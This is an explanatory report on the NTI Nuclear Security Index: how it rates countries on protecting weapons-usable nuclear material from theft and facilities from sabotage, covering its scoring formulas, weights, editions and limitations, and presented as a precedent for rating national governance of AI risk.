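# The NTI Nuclear Security Index as a Precedent for Rating How Countries Govern Catastrophic Risk

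## What does the index rate, and why was it created?

The NTI Nuclear Security Index (NTI Index) is a public rating of how well governments protect nuclear materials against theft and nuclear facilities against sabotage. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., has published it since January 2012 with a research arm of the Economist Group, which publishes *The Economist*. The seventh edition, released on 15 September 2026, gives 175 countries and Taiwan each a score from 0 to 100 in at least one of three rankings. Fourteen years of scores make the index a precedent worth studying for rating governments on other catastrophic risks, such as the risk from advanced AI, where a few countries host the developers of the most capable models.

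NTI assigns countries to rankings based on what they have on their territory. The 22 countries with 1 kilogram or more of weapons-usable nuclear material are in the materials ranking (which NTI calls "Theft: Secure Materials"), where NTI scores what they do to prevent its theft. The other 154 countries and areas are in the support ranking ("Theft: Support Global Efforts"). They have little or no such material, but a smuggler could hide there or pass through, so NTI scores what they contribute to global nuclear security efforts. The sabotage ranking ("Sabotage: Protect Facilities") covers 48 countries and areas with power reactors, larger research reactors or similar plants. It overlaps with the other two rankings. The United States, for example, is in both the materials and sabotage rankings.

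### The material a bomb needs

Two substances account for nearly all weapons-usable nuclear material. The first is highly enriched uranium (HEU). Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment plants raise that share. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to less than 5 percent. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 percent, and the first edition of the index (NTI 2012) used the same threshold.

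The second is separated plutonium. Plutonium forms inside a reactor as uranium fuel absorbs neutrons. In spent fuel, it is mixed with waste products so radioactive that a thief could hardly handle it. Reprocessing plants remove that protection by dissolving the fuel and extracting the plutonium. NTI also counts the plutonium in fresh mixed oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium that some power reactors burn.

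It takes only a small amount of plutonium or HEU to make a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, uses a unit called the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device can't be ruled out. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for the uranium-235 in HEU. According to the IAEA's 2022 glossary, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, the unit allows for material lost in processing and is not the same as a critical mass, the minimum needed to sustain a chain reaction.

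NTI's threshold of 1 kilogram is an eighth of a significant quantity of plutonium, so a country can be ranked among those holding material without having enough for one bomb. The low threshold makes sense if thieves can combine small amounts from separate thefts. At the other extreme, Russia and the United States together hold 79 percent of the world's stock, according to NTI's summary of the latest edition (NTI 2026).

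### What falls outside the rating

Nuclear security deals with people who want to steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant, while nuclear safety deals with accidents, such as the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima after a tsunami cut the power to the cooling pumps. The two overlap, since a saboteur could cut the same power. But a safety engineer estimates how often equipment fails, and a security planner has to guess how an adversary will adapt.

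Despite their name, safeguards are different from nuclear security. They are the accounts and inspections the IAEA uses to check that a government has not diverted civilian nuclear material into a weapons programme. In nuclear security, the government is responsible for protecting the material. Disarmament means reducing or abolishing nuclear arsenals.

NTI's *Economist Impact Methodology*, the technical document for the 2023 edition, puts safety, disarmament, proliferation and smuggling outside the direct scope of the index. The index still overlaps slightly with these topics. A country earns points for having a safeguards agreement, and it loses points in the materials ranking if its stock of weapons-usable material is large or growing, on the reasoning that more material gives thieves more targets. But a country with nuclear weapons can still score well, and the index does not rate whether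 it should have them.

NTI does not score low-enriched uranium or the radioactive sources that hospitals and industry use. Someone could use these sources to make a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Since 2020, NTI has reviewed national policies on these sources in a separate assessment, without scores or ranks.

### Thin rules and no inspector

The IAEA does not police the security of nuclear material, though many people assume it does, and NTI used two pages of the first edition to explain why. Safeguards inspectors can find out after the fact that material has gone missing, but they do not guard it. A commission on the agency's future reported in 2008 that no programme existed under which inspectors systematically reported security weaknesses. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which hold most of the material, choose which of their facilities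 to open to inspection, and the IAEA has the money to visit only a small share of those. The agency offers advice, training and peer reviews on security, but governments decide whether to ask for them. In 2012, most of the money for this work came from donations rather than the agency's regular budget.

Treaty law was even more limited. The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM) set protection standards only for civilian material in international transport. A 2005 Amendment extended the duty of protection to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport, and required states to prosecute thieves, smugglers and saboteurs. When the first NTI Index appeared, 29 of the 32 countries that then held material had ratified the original convention, but only 17 had ratified the Amendment, which did not enter into force until May 2016. According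 to Neakrase (2026), in *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*, the amended treaty remains the only legally binding agreement that requires physical protection of both materials and facilities. Forty-seven countries have yet to ratify the Amendment. The treaty also leaves the protection of military stocks to the states that hold them and provides for no inspections.

The detailed guidance is in the IAEA's Information Circular 225 (INFCIRC/225), which has no legal force of its own. It recommends how to protect nuclear material and plants, with stricter measures for larger and more dangerous quantities. Governments can write these recommendations into national law or ignore them. The IAEA revised the document in 2011, for the first time since the attacks of September 2001, and The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that another revision is under way.

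In 2004, the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 1540 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The resolution binds every UN member and requires governments to maintain "appropriate effective" physical protection and accounting for the relevant materials. The Council did not define that phrase, so a government could arguably comply with a weak regime. The committee that follows up on the resolution relies on what governments report about themselves.

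In 2012, no agreed minimum security standard applied to every site with highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and there was no official public inventory of who held how much. No institution had a mandate to compare countries' nuclear security. NTI could not set legally binding standards, but it could make that comparison.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

Political attention was unusually high then. In April 2010 President Barack Obama brought the leaders of 47 countries to Washington for the first Nuclear Security Summit. Others followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Leaders brought national pledges to the summits, which produced no treaty. Groups of like-minded governments also signed joint statements, which diplomats called "gift baskets", on particular problems such as transport security or employees who might help a thief. Neakrase counts 11 of these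 statements, several of which later became IAEA circulars that any country can endorse.

Neakrase, who works at NTI, credits the summits with persuading fifteen countries to give up their civilian stocks of weapons-usable material and enough countries to ratify the 2005 Amendment for it to enter into force. The IAEA's security office also gained status and money. The summits may not deserve all the credit for the removals, which had started long before. NTI listed 19 countries, plus Taiwan, that had cleared out their material between 1992 and 2010, most with the help of US government programmes. Events after the summits are better evidence that they mattered. Since 2016 only two more countries have eliminated their stocks. A contact group of senior officials, meant to keep up the momentum, went dormant during the pandemic, and in 2024 the ministers at the IAEA's security conference failed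 for the first time to agree on a declaration.

NTI timed the index to the nuclear security summits, releasing each of the first three editions a few months before one. By NTI's account, these editions helped shape the agenda and tracked whether governments had kept their promises. Later editions have had no summit to inform. NTI launched the 2026 edition with the United Kingdom's energy department at an event alongside the IAEA's annual conference, under the title *Agenda for a New Era of Leadership*.

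### NTI, its partner and their aims

Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, and Sam Nunn, a former US senator, set up NTI in 2001. Nunn was also a namesake of the earlier Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet republics secure and dismantle weapons after the Cold War. Turner and Nunn co-chaired NTI when the index began, and its board had members from nine countries. Nunn saw the need for a shared public account of nuclear security, and Joan Rohlfing, then NTI's president, worked out how to produce one. Scott Roecker, the vice president for nuclear materials security, leads the work today.

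NTI knew the subject but had no experience in rating countries. It worked with the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), which had built indices before and had a network of 900 analysts and contributors around the world. NTI and an international panel of experts decided what good security consists of and how much each part should count, while the EIU gathered the data and built the model. The choice of partner also shaped the index in small ways. The EIU's existing country data supplied the scores for corruption and political stability, and the coverage of its Risk Briefing service determined how many countries without material NTI could include.

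The partner's name in the index's documents has changed from EIU to Economist Impact and then to Economist Enterprise, so older and newer editions can seem to credit different firms. EIU is still a brand within Economist Enterprise.

NTI funded the first edition with its own money and grants from three American foundations: the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the MacArthur Foundation and the Peter G. Peterson Foundation. Its launch announcement named no government among the funders (NTI, 2012), which helped the project avoid suspicion of government influence. But NTI is not neutral, because it campaigns for many of the policies that earn points. The head of the World Institute for Nuclear Security, a professional body in Vienna, sat on the first expert panel, and by 2023 a government could earn a point by contributing to that institute. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but it does mean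 that they measure agreement with one school of thought about what security requires, at a time when governments had not agreed on this among themselves.

The founders said they wanted to start an international discussion about priorities, and to get governments to reassure one another and reduce risks. In his foreword, Nunn justified these aims by arguing that terrorists will go where material is easiest to take, whatever the size of the stock, so every country has a stake in security in the weakest one. He also hoped that an independent international body would eventually take over the job, but NTI still does it.

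The people involved differed on whether the ranking was meant to embarrass countries that scored poorly. Nunn insisted that the index was "not about congratulating some and chastising others". Roger Howsley, the World Institute's director, thought it was powerful because countries would want to raise their rank and would have to become more open to do so. Only Howsley described how the ranking could change countries' behavior, and a rating of another risk would rely on the same mechanism.

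### A composite index and its seven editions

The NTI Index is a composite index. The compiler converts many separate measurements to a common scale, multiplies each by a weight that reflects its importance, and adds the results into a single score. Economists use this method for things that nobody can observe directly, such as a country's competitiveness.

The most useful facts for judging nuclear security, such as the thickness of a vault wall or the number of guards on a night shift, are secret and should be. NTI and its partner therefore score mostly public information, above all laws and regulations. NTI openly states its assumption that a country with the right rules on paper is more likely to have sound security at its sites than a country without them.

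The first two editions were called the Nuclear Materials Security Index. NTI dropped "Materials" in 2016, when it added the sabotage ranking. Over the same years, the materials ranking shrank from 32 countries to 22, as ten countries removed all or most of their stocks and moved to the support ranking. The table's support figures for 2014, 2016 and 2018 follow from those moves, because the two rankings together have covered 176 countries and areas from the start.

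| Edition | Materials ranking | Support ranking | Sabotage ranking | Main addition or change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | 32 | 144 | none | First edition, with 18 indicators for material-holding countries |
| January 2014 | 25 | 151 | none | A 19th indicator; seven countries leave the materials ranking |
| January 2016 | 24 | 152 | introduced | Sabotage ranking |
| September 2018 | 22 | 154 | 45 | Argentina and Poland leave the materials ranking |
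| July 2020 | 22 | 154 | 47 | Unscored assessment of radioactive sources |
| July 2023 | 22 | 154 | 47 | Revised measures of the assurances countries give one another |
| September 2026 | 22 | 154 | 48 | Questions on reprocessing and on protecting facilities in wartime; revised cybersecurity questions |

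## How is a country's score calculated?

For the 2023 edition, researchers at Economist Impact spent about nine months reading laws, regulations, licensing conditions, official reports and news coverage, according to NTI's *Economist Impact Methodology Theft and Sabotage*. They used these sources to answer a fixed list of questions about each country, then added up the points and multiplied the results by index weights. Governments with nuclear material or facilities could check their draft scores. NTI revised the questions for 2026 but kept this structure.

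### Turning laws into points

NTI calls each scored question a subindicator. It groups related subindicators into indicators, such as cybersecurity, and related indicators into five categories. In 2023 the materials ranking had 74 subindicators, the sabotage ranking 67 and the support ranking 29.

Economist Impact asked yes-or-no questions wherever it could. For example, it asked whether a country's regulations or licences require nuclear facilities to be protected against cyberattacks. A yes earns one point and a no earns none. NTI prefers this format because a second team of researchers would probably reach the same answers, whereas two teams might disagree about how good the protection is. But a vague rule can earn the same point as a detailed one.

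The researchers applied the questions strictly. A law that protects critical infrastructure in general earns cybersecurity points only if it specifically covers nuclear facilities. A government earns points for reporting publicly on its progress in nuclear security only if it describes specific steps from the previous two years, and does so in connection with an international meeting on the subject. Announcing that it has ratified a treaty is not enough.

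Some questions have more than two possible answers. For example, NTI gives up to 5 points for using the International Physical Protection Advisory Service, which runs the IAEA's peer-review missions. A government that has never hosted a mission or shown any interest in one gets 0. Publicly requesting a mission earns 1 point, and having hosted one earns 2, or 3 if it took place in the past five years. Publishing a summary of a recent mission's results raises the score to 4, and publishing the full report raises it to 5. In 2023, NTI added the point for requesting a mission because not every country is able to receive one.

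Questions like these work best when regulations tell operators exactly what to do. Some regulators now specify only the result, such as withstanding an armed attack, and leave each operator to work out how. Instead of drug testing at fixed intervals, a plant might train all staff to notice and report odd behaviour in colleagues. A researcher looking for a drug-testing rule would find none, though security at the plant might be just as good. Economist Impact decided such cases one by one and expected them to have a growing effect on the rankings.

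Researchers cannot learn from a country's laws how much nuclear material it has, and most countries do not declare all of it, so Economist Impact combined declarations to the IAEA with estimates from the Institute for Science and International Security and the International Panel on Fissile Materials. Where a source gave a range, the researchers used the midpoint. They then sorted countries into broad bands so that small errors would not change a score. They also used bands for the number of sites, with 3 points for a single site and 0 for 100 or more.

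EIU analysts rate political stability, governance and corruption by judging present conditions and forecasting future ones. The EIU treats the underlying information as proprietary, so readers can't trace these ratings to a public text, as they can with scores based on regulations. In 2023 the ratings made up 12 percent of the total score in the materials ranking and almost 19 percent in the support ranking, a large share for an index that NTI presents as transparent.

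### From points to a total

The rest is arithmetic. For each indicator, the researchers divide the points a country earned by the maximum and put the result on a scale from 0 to 100:

I = 100 × (Σs ÷ Σm)

Here, I is the indicator score, s is the number of points the country earned on a subindicator, m is the most it could have earned, and Σ means "add up".

On-site physical protection had four subindicators in 2023. Three were worth 1 point each and covered whether physical protection is mandatory, whether there are on-site reviews of security, and whether the country has a "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers a site must be able to withstand. The fourth, on tests and assessments, was worth 2 points, making the maximum 5. A country with 4 points therefore scored 100 × (4 ÷ 5) = 80.

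Two more steps turn the indicator scores into a total:

C = Σ(w × I)

S = Σ(W × C)

A category's score C is the sum of its indicator scores, each multiplied by its weight w within the category. The overall score S is the sum of the category scores, each multiplied by its weight W. The weights add up to 1 at each level, so S also runs from 0 to 100.

NTI works through Australia's 2023 score in the materials ranking as an example. In the category for quantities and sites, Australia scored 100 for the size of its stock, 100 for its sites and transport, and 75 for whether the stock was growing or shrinking. These scores have weights of about 38, 38 and 25 percent, which gives a category score of 94. Australia's scores in the other four categories were 89, 96, 100 and 89, and the weighted sum of all five was 93.

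NTI also rescales category scores before adding them up. It subtracts the lowest value in the ranking from each score and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest. This made no difference to Australia's score for quantities and sites, because the lowest value was 0 and the highest was 100. But if the lowest had been 40 and the highest 90, a raw score of 65 would have become 50. A country's score can therefore change when the highest or lowest score changes, even if its own laws do not.

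Scores of 0 and 100 are the lowest and highest that the questions allow. NTI warns against reading them as no security and perfect security.

The voluntary commitments indicator is an exception to the usual rule. It has nine subindicators worth 1 point each, but NTI caps the total at 6. The nine include giving money to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund, taking part in its trafficking database, and sending a minister to its security conference. NTI does not explain the cap in its methodology, but one advantage is that a country can get full marks without making all nine commitments.

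That flexibility matters when a group suspends its work. One of the nine points in 2023 was for membership of the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism. The United States and Russia founded the initiative in 2006, and it paused its work after Russia invaded Ukraine. NTI (2026) counts 63 members of its successor, the Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism, and Russia, China and India are not among them.

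### The five categories and their weights

The table shows the weights used in the 2023 index. The 2026 edition has the same five categories, but the weights may differ because NTI revises its framework for every edition.

| Category | What it covers | Materials ranking | Support ranking | Sabotage ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities and Sites | How much material there is, at how many sites, and whether the stock is growing; only the number of sites in the sabotage ranking | 19% | not used | 5% |
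| Security and Control Measures | Rules on guarding, accounting, staff vetting, emergency response, cybersecurity and security culture | 27% | not used | 30% |
| Global Norms | Treaties, voluntary commitments and, for countries with material or facilities, openness towards other countries | 19% | 45% | 23% |
| Domestic Commitments and Capacity | National laws that carry out international duties and, for countries with material or facilities, an independent regulator | 19% | 30% | 23% |
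| Risk Environment | Political stability, governance, corruption, terrorism and crime | 16% | 25% | 19% |

The Security and Control Measures category covers the rules that apply inside a nuclear site. It has the largest weight in the materials and sabotage rankings, but accounts for less than a third of the total score. Much of the rest depends on a country's diplomacy, legislation and general political conditions. A nuclear regulator can't do much about corruption elsewhere in government, for instance, though that corruption could help a thief get past the guards.

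NTI and its partner set the weights after long discussions with the International Panel of Experts. They chose this over a purely statistical method because they wanted the weights to reflect what matters in practice. The methodology lists the weights but does not explain how the panel arrived at particular numbers, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

The 2026 panel had 14 members, whom NTI lists by name. They came from universities, think tanks, industry and government, and from countries including Argentina, India, Japan, Nigeria and South Korea. A second group of 11 people, including five from the main panel, advised on the risk environment. Two specialists helped revise the cybersecurity questions, one from Sandia National Laboratories and one from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American nuclear industry's trade association.

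The experts advised in a personal capacity, and NTI says that taking part does not imply endorsement of the index. But the main panel included an adviser at the security ministry of Argentina, a country in the sabotage ranking. Such overlap is hard to avoid because the field is small and many people with practical experience work for governments or nuclear operators. Including them gives NTI expertise it would otherwise lack, but makes the panel somewhat less independent of the countries being rated.

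### What a single answer is worth

The index weights can make one question far more valuable than another. In 2023 NTI asked a single yes-or-no question about whether a country had an independent regulatory agency. In the sabotage ranking, the answer supplied 42 percent of Domestic Commitments and Capacity, which in turn supplied 23 percent of the total. Losing the point would therefore cost a country:

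100 × 0.42 × 0.23 = 9.7 points

No other question counted for as much as whether a country had an independent regulator. The six questions in the cybersecurity indicator were together worth 5.4 points in the same ranking, so a country would lose more by giving up its independent regulator than by repealing every cybersecurity rule for its nuclear plants. There is a case for this weighting, because rules mean little if nobody independent enforces them, but it makes the total depend heavily on one judgment about what counts as independent. For China and Russia, Economist Impact relied on outside experts or secondary sources to make that judgment.

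Another question is whether nuclear workers must report suspicious behaviour to an official authority or their employer. Only 26 of the 50 countries and areas with material or facilities require this. In its 2026 article, NTI calls insiders the greatest threat to a nuclear facility and says they played a part in nearly all documented cases of theft or sabotage. Yet in 2023 the reporting question supplied just 1 of the 11 points for insider threat prevention. Adding the requirement would have raised a country's sabotage score by about half a point, while having an independent regulator was worth almost 18 times as much.

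Index weights apply only to indicators and categories. Within an indicator, a question's influence depends on how many points its answer can earn, so a yes-or-no question worth 1 point has little influence compared with one worth 4. NTI adjusted for this in the indicator on terrorism and crime, where one question asks whether a domestic terrorist threat exists. Scoring that question as 0 or 1 would have made it worth at most 1 of the indicator's 13 points. NTI scored it as 0 or 8 instead, which raised its share to 8 of 20.

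### A model that lets users change the weights

Readers who disagree with the panel can put in their own weights. For the 2023 edition, NTI published an Excel workbook for each ranking, in which users can change any category or indicator weight and see the effect on scores and ranks. They can also compare countries side by side or show only the members of a region or treaty. For the 2026 edition, NTI's website links to data models hosted by Economist Enterprise.

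The workbooks also include preset alternative weights. "Neutral" weights treat all categories as equally important, and "equal" weights do the same for all indicators. The materials and sabotage rankings also have a set of weights derived by a statistical method, but NTI does not recommend replacing the panel's weights with the statistical weights.

The choice of weights matters more for countries with uneven scores across categories. Australia scored between 89 and 100 in every category in 2023, so equal weights would move its total only from 93 to 94. In the sabotage ranking, equal weights would make an independent regulator worth 5.6 points instead of 9.7.

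In 2012 two analysts at India's Institute for Defence Studies and Analysis, Viyyanna Sastry and Rajiv Nayan, objected that countries with large stocks and many sites scored worse in the first edition than countries with small stocks. Nayan said it was a flawed assumption that more material automatically means less security, because this ignored how well prepared a country was. Their complaint was about exposure (how much dangerous material or activity a country has), as distinct from how well the country governs that material or activity.

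The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that leaving out exposure would have moved the United States up to second place and the United Kingdom to fourth. India, the critics' own country, would have moved only from 28th to 27th. NTI used its own model to show that India's low rank had other causes. But the results for the United States and the United Kingdom supported the broader objection, because readers who saw only the headline ranking could easily have mistaken large stocks for weak protection.

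Including exposure in the total makes sense if the total measures risk, since more sites mean more targets, but less sense if it measures how well a government is doing its job, especially when the stock was built up decades ago. NTI combines exposure and government performance in one number but also publishes the category scores, so readers can separate them.

### Giving governments a chance to correct the draft

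Before publishing, NTI and its partner let governments check and correct their draft scores, a step called data confirmation. In 2023 they offered this to the 49 countries and areas with weapons-usable material, relevant nuclear facilities or both, but not to the other 127, which are only in the support ranking.

Each government received a form with its preliminary scores and could agree or disagree with each one. If it disagreed, it could propose a different answer and justify it. Economist Impact contacted officials again if a reply was unclear, then decided whether to change the score. Governments had from early December 2022 to mid-March 2023 to respond, and 26 of the 49 did.

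Data confirmation catches mistakes, such as a regulation that the researchers overlooked. It also gives NTI information that governments do not publish but are willing to describe. When the researchers found no public rules on a topic, they asked the government whether any existed and could take the reply into account.

But officials have more incentive to report a point their country was wrongly denied than one it was wrongly given, so corrections may raise scores more often than they lower them, particularly for countries that take part. NTI also reports that a few governments' replies contradicted what they had said for earlier editions. Economist Impact asked them about the discrepancies and, if it got no answer, did more research or made what it considered a reasonable assumption.

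### Countries that keep their rules secret

Israel and North Korea publish no nuclear security regulations. China and Iran publish some and keep others confidential. If such a government also declines to answer questions, Economist Impact can use a proxy (something observable that stands in for what is hidden), rely on expert judgment, or give a zero.

NTI used military sophistication as the proxy for on-site physical protection in Iran, Israel and North Korea, because their armed or security forces guard the sites. A country with old or obsolete equipment and no military research gets 0 points, and one with highly advanced equipment and huge investment gets 4. The indicator has a maximum of 5, so none of the three can score above 80 on it. NTI withholds the last point on the grounds that a country should not get full marks for security that outsiders cannot examine.

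Economist Impact also assumed that military control implies certain other measures, such as armed response to an attack. It gave Israel partial credit for cybersecurity because the Israeli military has a unit that defends critical computer systems. For China, it asked experts on Chinese nuclear policy, who confirmed that facilities vet their staff even though the regulations do not say clearly how.

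The index was stricter about how Israel keeps track of its nuclear material. Economist Impact and its experts thought Israel very probably had accounting rules, but they didn't count military strength as evidence of this, because soldiers who guard a site don't usually keep its inventory. They scored Israel conservatively and left it to the Israeli government to show that it had a system in place.

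NTI gives secretive countries low scores because other countries are less confident in a country's security when they lack information about it, even if that security is excellent. Low scores also give governments a reason to publish their rules. If NTI left the score blank instead, a government with weak rules could avoid a bad score by hiding them.

The weakness of this approach is that the score no longer separates poor security from poor transparency. NTI already has an indicator for openness, which covers things like publishing regulations and declaring stocks and was worth about 5 points of the total in the 2023 materials ranking. A secretive country loses points there and can lose more on each security question it leaves unanswered. The military proxy may instead overstate security, since a country with advanced fighter jets may still fail to check bags at the gate of a nuclear site.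 Scores for these countries are therefore less certain than the others, but the ranking presents them all in the same way.

Taiwan has published detailed regulations, but its diplomatic status keeps it out of the IAEA, the UN and most treaties. Economist Impact therefore gave it credit for following the rules that a treaty would impose. For example, Taiwan gets the point for the 2005 Amendment to the CPPNM from the 2016 edition onwards, because an agreement with the United States that took effect in June 2014 legally binds it to comply.

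### What NTI changed for 2026

NTI substantially revised the cybersecurity questions to reflect current practice in protecting sensitive digital systems and managing risks from suppliers, whose software or equipment could give an attacker a way into a plant. Elsewhere in the same category, NTI gives more credit to countries that require regular tests of their security plans. It found that only 12 of the 50 countries and areas with material or facilities require annual cybersecurity assessments. Thirty-three hold joint exercises between a site's own guards and outside forces such as the police, but only 21 do so annually.

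A second set of questions covers the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from making reactor fuel to disposing of it. NTI now asks whether a country has enrichment or reprocessing plants, reprocesses its spent fuel, sends it abroad for reprocessing, or burns plutonium-based fuel in its reactors. It also asks about progress towards permanent disposal of spent fuel. Some of these questions are in the sabotage ranking's first category, which used to count only sites.

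The security argument against reprocessing is that it makes plutonium easier to steal. But governments may also choose reprocessing to get more energy out of their uranium. NTI campaigns for permanent disposal to minimise weapons-usable material, and lists this among its 2026 recommendations. A government that favours reprocessing may fairly reply that these questions rate its choice of fuel cycle as well as how well it protects its nuclear material.

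NTI also changed how it measures conflict. In 2023, the EIU rated each country as a whole for armed conflict and violent unrest. For 2026, NTI mapped fighting and violent demonstrations and scored them by their distance from nuclear facilities. Its sources included the Conflict Barometer, which the Heidelberg Institute for International Conflict Research publishes, and a dataset of individual events called Armed Conflict Location & Event Data. This is a clear improvement for large countries, where a war in a remote border region may pose little danger to a distant reactor. The new scores should also be easier for outsiders to check than the EIU's ratings.

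Wartime attacks on nuclear plants led NTI to add two criteria under Global Norms. Countries now earn credit for ratifying Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty on the conduct of war, and for supporting the IAEA's seven principles for nuclear safety and security during armed conflict. NTI also began giving governments credit for setting up institutions that help regulators, such as nuclear security training and support centres and cybersecurity research centres.

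### Rescoring earlier editions

When NTI changes the questions, new scores can't be compared with old ones. If it adds a question that most countries fail, those countries' scores drop even though their security is the same. NTI therefore recalculates the scores from every earlier edition under the newest framework.

To rescore earlier editions after adding a question, researchers have to work out how a country would have answered it at the time. Sometimes they only need a date. In 2023 NTI added a point for subscribing to an IAEA circular on insider threats, INFCIRC/908. A country that subscribed in 2017 got the point for 2018 and 2020, but not for earlier editions. Regulations are harder to date. When the researchers could not tell whether a requirement had already existed, they asked the government during data confirmation. If that failed, they made an assumption based on what they knew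 of recent changes in the law.

NTI also uses rescoring to correct errors. If researchers discover that they missed a law in 2020, they change the 2020 score so the discovery doesn't look like an improvement in 2023. The revised scores are therefore more accurate than the originals, but NTI revises all past scores again with each edition, and some of them rest on assumptions about what governments required more than a decade ago.

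Rescoring also applies today's priorities to governments that could not have known about them. No country could have subscribed to INFCIRC/908 in 2012, because the circular did not exist, so every country gets 0 for it in that year. Later subscriptions count as progress, and in a sense they are, but part of the rise in scores since 2012 comes from new opportunities to earn points.

Scores from different published reports are not comparable. A country's score in the 2020 report, for example, is based on a different set of questions from its score in the 2023 report. To measure the change between those years, a reader has to take both scores from the 2023 model or a later one.

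## Why are there separate rankings for theft and sabotage?

NTI (2023) distinguishes theft from sabotage by outcome. Stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU) could be used in a nuclear bomb, while sabotage could cause a dangerous release of radiation. The sites at risk also differ. A bomb-maker could use HEU metal stolen from a vault, but HEU is only weakly radioactive, so blowing up the vault would do little harm outside the site. Most power reactors run on fuel that can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment, but an attacker who wrecked the cooling system could contaminate a whole region.

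Guarding against theft also differs from guarding against sabotage. Thieves have to get the material out, which gives guards and police a second chance to stop them, but saboteurs only have to reach the right equipment. A country could be good at preventing one crime and poor at preventing the other, and a single score would hide the difference.

### Who has material worth stealing

In 2023, 22 countries had at least 1 kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material. Nine of them had nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea). The other 13 were Australia, Belarus, Belgium, Canada, Germany, Iran, Italy, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, South Africa and Switzerland.

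NTI counts material in the country where it is stored, regardless of who owns it, so Japanese plutonium stored in Britain adds to the British total. It counts HEU in spent fuel but not plutonium. For fresh mixed oxide fuel, Economist Impact uses the plutonium content that a country reports or assumes a content of 5 to 8 percent. On that assumption, 12.5 to 20 kilograms of the fuel would put a country over the threshold.

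The threshold is even lower for HEU than for plutonium as a share of the IAEA's significant quantity. A kilogram of uranium enriched to 20 percent contains only 0.2 kilograms of uranium-235, or 1/125 of a significant quantity. Even at 90 percent enrichment, the fraction is about 1/28.

Thieves could combine small amounts, and estimates of national stocks are uncertain enough that it is safer to include a country than to miss one. INFCIRC/225 also recommends stricter measures for HEU containing more than 1 kilogram of uranium-235.

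A threshold of zero would include every country with a few grams in a laboratory. NTI acknowledges that some countries may have more than 1 kilogram in total, held in gram quantities at many places. It can't add up such small amounts from public sources, so it puts these countries in the support ranking.

### What NTI expects of the other 154

Smugglers could hide in or pass through the 154 countries and areas in the support ranking, so NTI scores these places only on international norms, domestic law and the risk environment.

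NTI also adapts its questions on crime and terrorism to each ranking. The materials ranking covers terrorist threats at home and in neighbouring countries. The support ranking covers organised crime instead, which makes sense where the main concern is smuggling.

The support ranking covers very different countries, from Spain and South Korea, which have large nuclear industries, to Barbados and Samoa. In 2023, voluntary commitments, such as paying into the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund or setting up a training centre, were worth about 15 of the 100 points. A small island state has little reason to make most of these commitments, so a low score may reflect its diplomacy more than how easily smugglers could use its ports. NTI came closest to rating border controls with a question, worth about 10 points, on how fully a country had carried out Resolution 1540, which requires them.

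### Who has a plant worth attacking

NTI (2014) scored 151 countries on only the three support categories. These countries included South Korea and Ukraine, so the index did not cover how either one guarded its nuclear power plants.

In the same year, an attacker at the Doel nuclear power plant in Belgium forced a reactor to shut down and caused about €30 million in damage. According to NTI, after seven years investigators had confirmed that an insider was responsible but lacked enough evidence to charge anyone.

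NTI (2016) introduced the sabotage ranking two years later, along with its first cybersecurity assessment. NTI offered briefings to the governments of all 47 countries in the materials or sabotage ranking. It held 36 briefings, and 25 governments reviewed their data.

A country or area enters the sabotage ranking if it has at least one of the following:

- a power reactor that is operating or that shut down within the past five years
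- a research reactor with a capacity of 2 megawatts or more
- a reprocessing plant
- a spent fuel pool that does not belong to an operating reactor and holds fuel discharged within the past five years

These rules pick out sites where sabotage could seriously harm the health of people living nearby. The threshold for research reactors is low compared with the output of a large power reactor, which produces around 3,000 megawatts of heat. The rules set five-year limits because spent fuel cools and becomes less radioactive with age.

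The United Arab Emirates and Jordan joined the sabotage ranking in 2020, after each had built a nuclear facility. The UAE has little or no weapons-usable material, so without the sabotage ranking NTI would score it only on its support for global efforts. But NTI lists the country's Barakah power plant, along with Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, as an example of a plant that has come under military attack. According to The National's *UAE ranks fourth globally for nuclear facility protection* (2026), the UAE has climbed the rankings and improved its scores on key measures.

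All of the 22 material-holding countries except Italy and Belarus were also in the 2023 sabotage ranking. Italy closed its last power reactors in 1990 and has only small research reactors. Belarus's absence is harder to explain, because an operating power reactor is enough to qualify and its first nuclear power plant began supplying electricity in 2020. The totals for 2026 also imply an overlap of 20 countries (22 + 48 − 50), though not necessarily the same ones.

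The other 27 countries and areas in the 2023 sabotage ranking had little or no weapons-usable material, and their governments were more willing to check their draft scores. Sixteen of the 27 replied to NTI, compared with 10 of the 22 material-holding countries. The United Kingdom was the only one of the nine countries with nuclear weapons to reply.

### How the questions differ

Most questions are the same in both rankings, including those on staff vetting, cybersecurity and political stability. NTI says the 2023 sabotage ranking had 8 questions of its own and left out 15 from the theft ranking. But its side-by-side comparison shows only 4 new questions and 11 omitted ones, which are in the table below. Both pairs of numbers fit the totals of 74 questions for theft and 67 for sabotage, so NTI may have counted four adapted questions as both omitted and new.

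| Subject | Only in the materials ranking | Only in the sabotage ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Size of the stock; plants that process material in bulk; frequency of transport; whether the stock is growing | None |
| Control and accounting | Measurement methods; inventory records; material balance areas | Protection graded by radiological consequences, for materials and for equipment (two questions); access control |
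| Transport | Security during transport | None |
| Treaties | IAEA safeguards agreement | Convention on Nuclear Safety |
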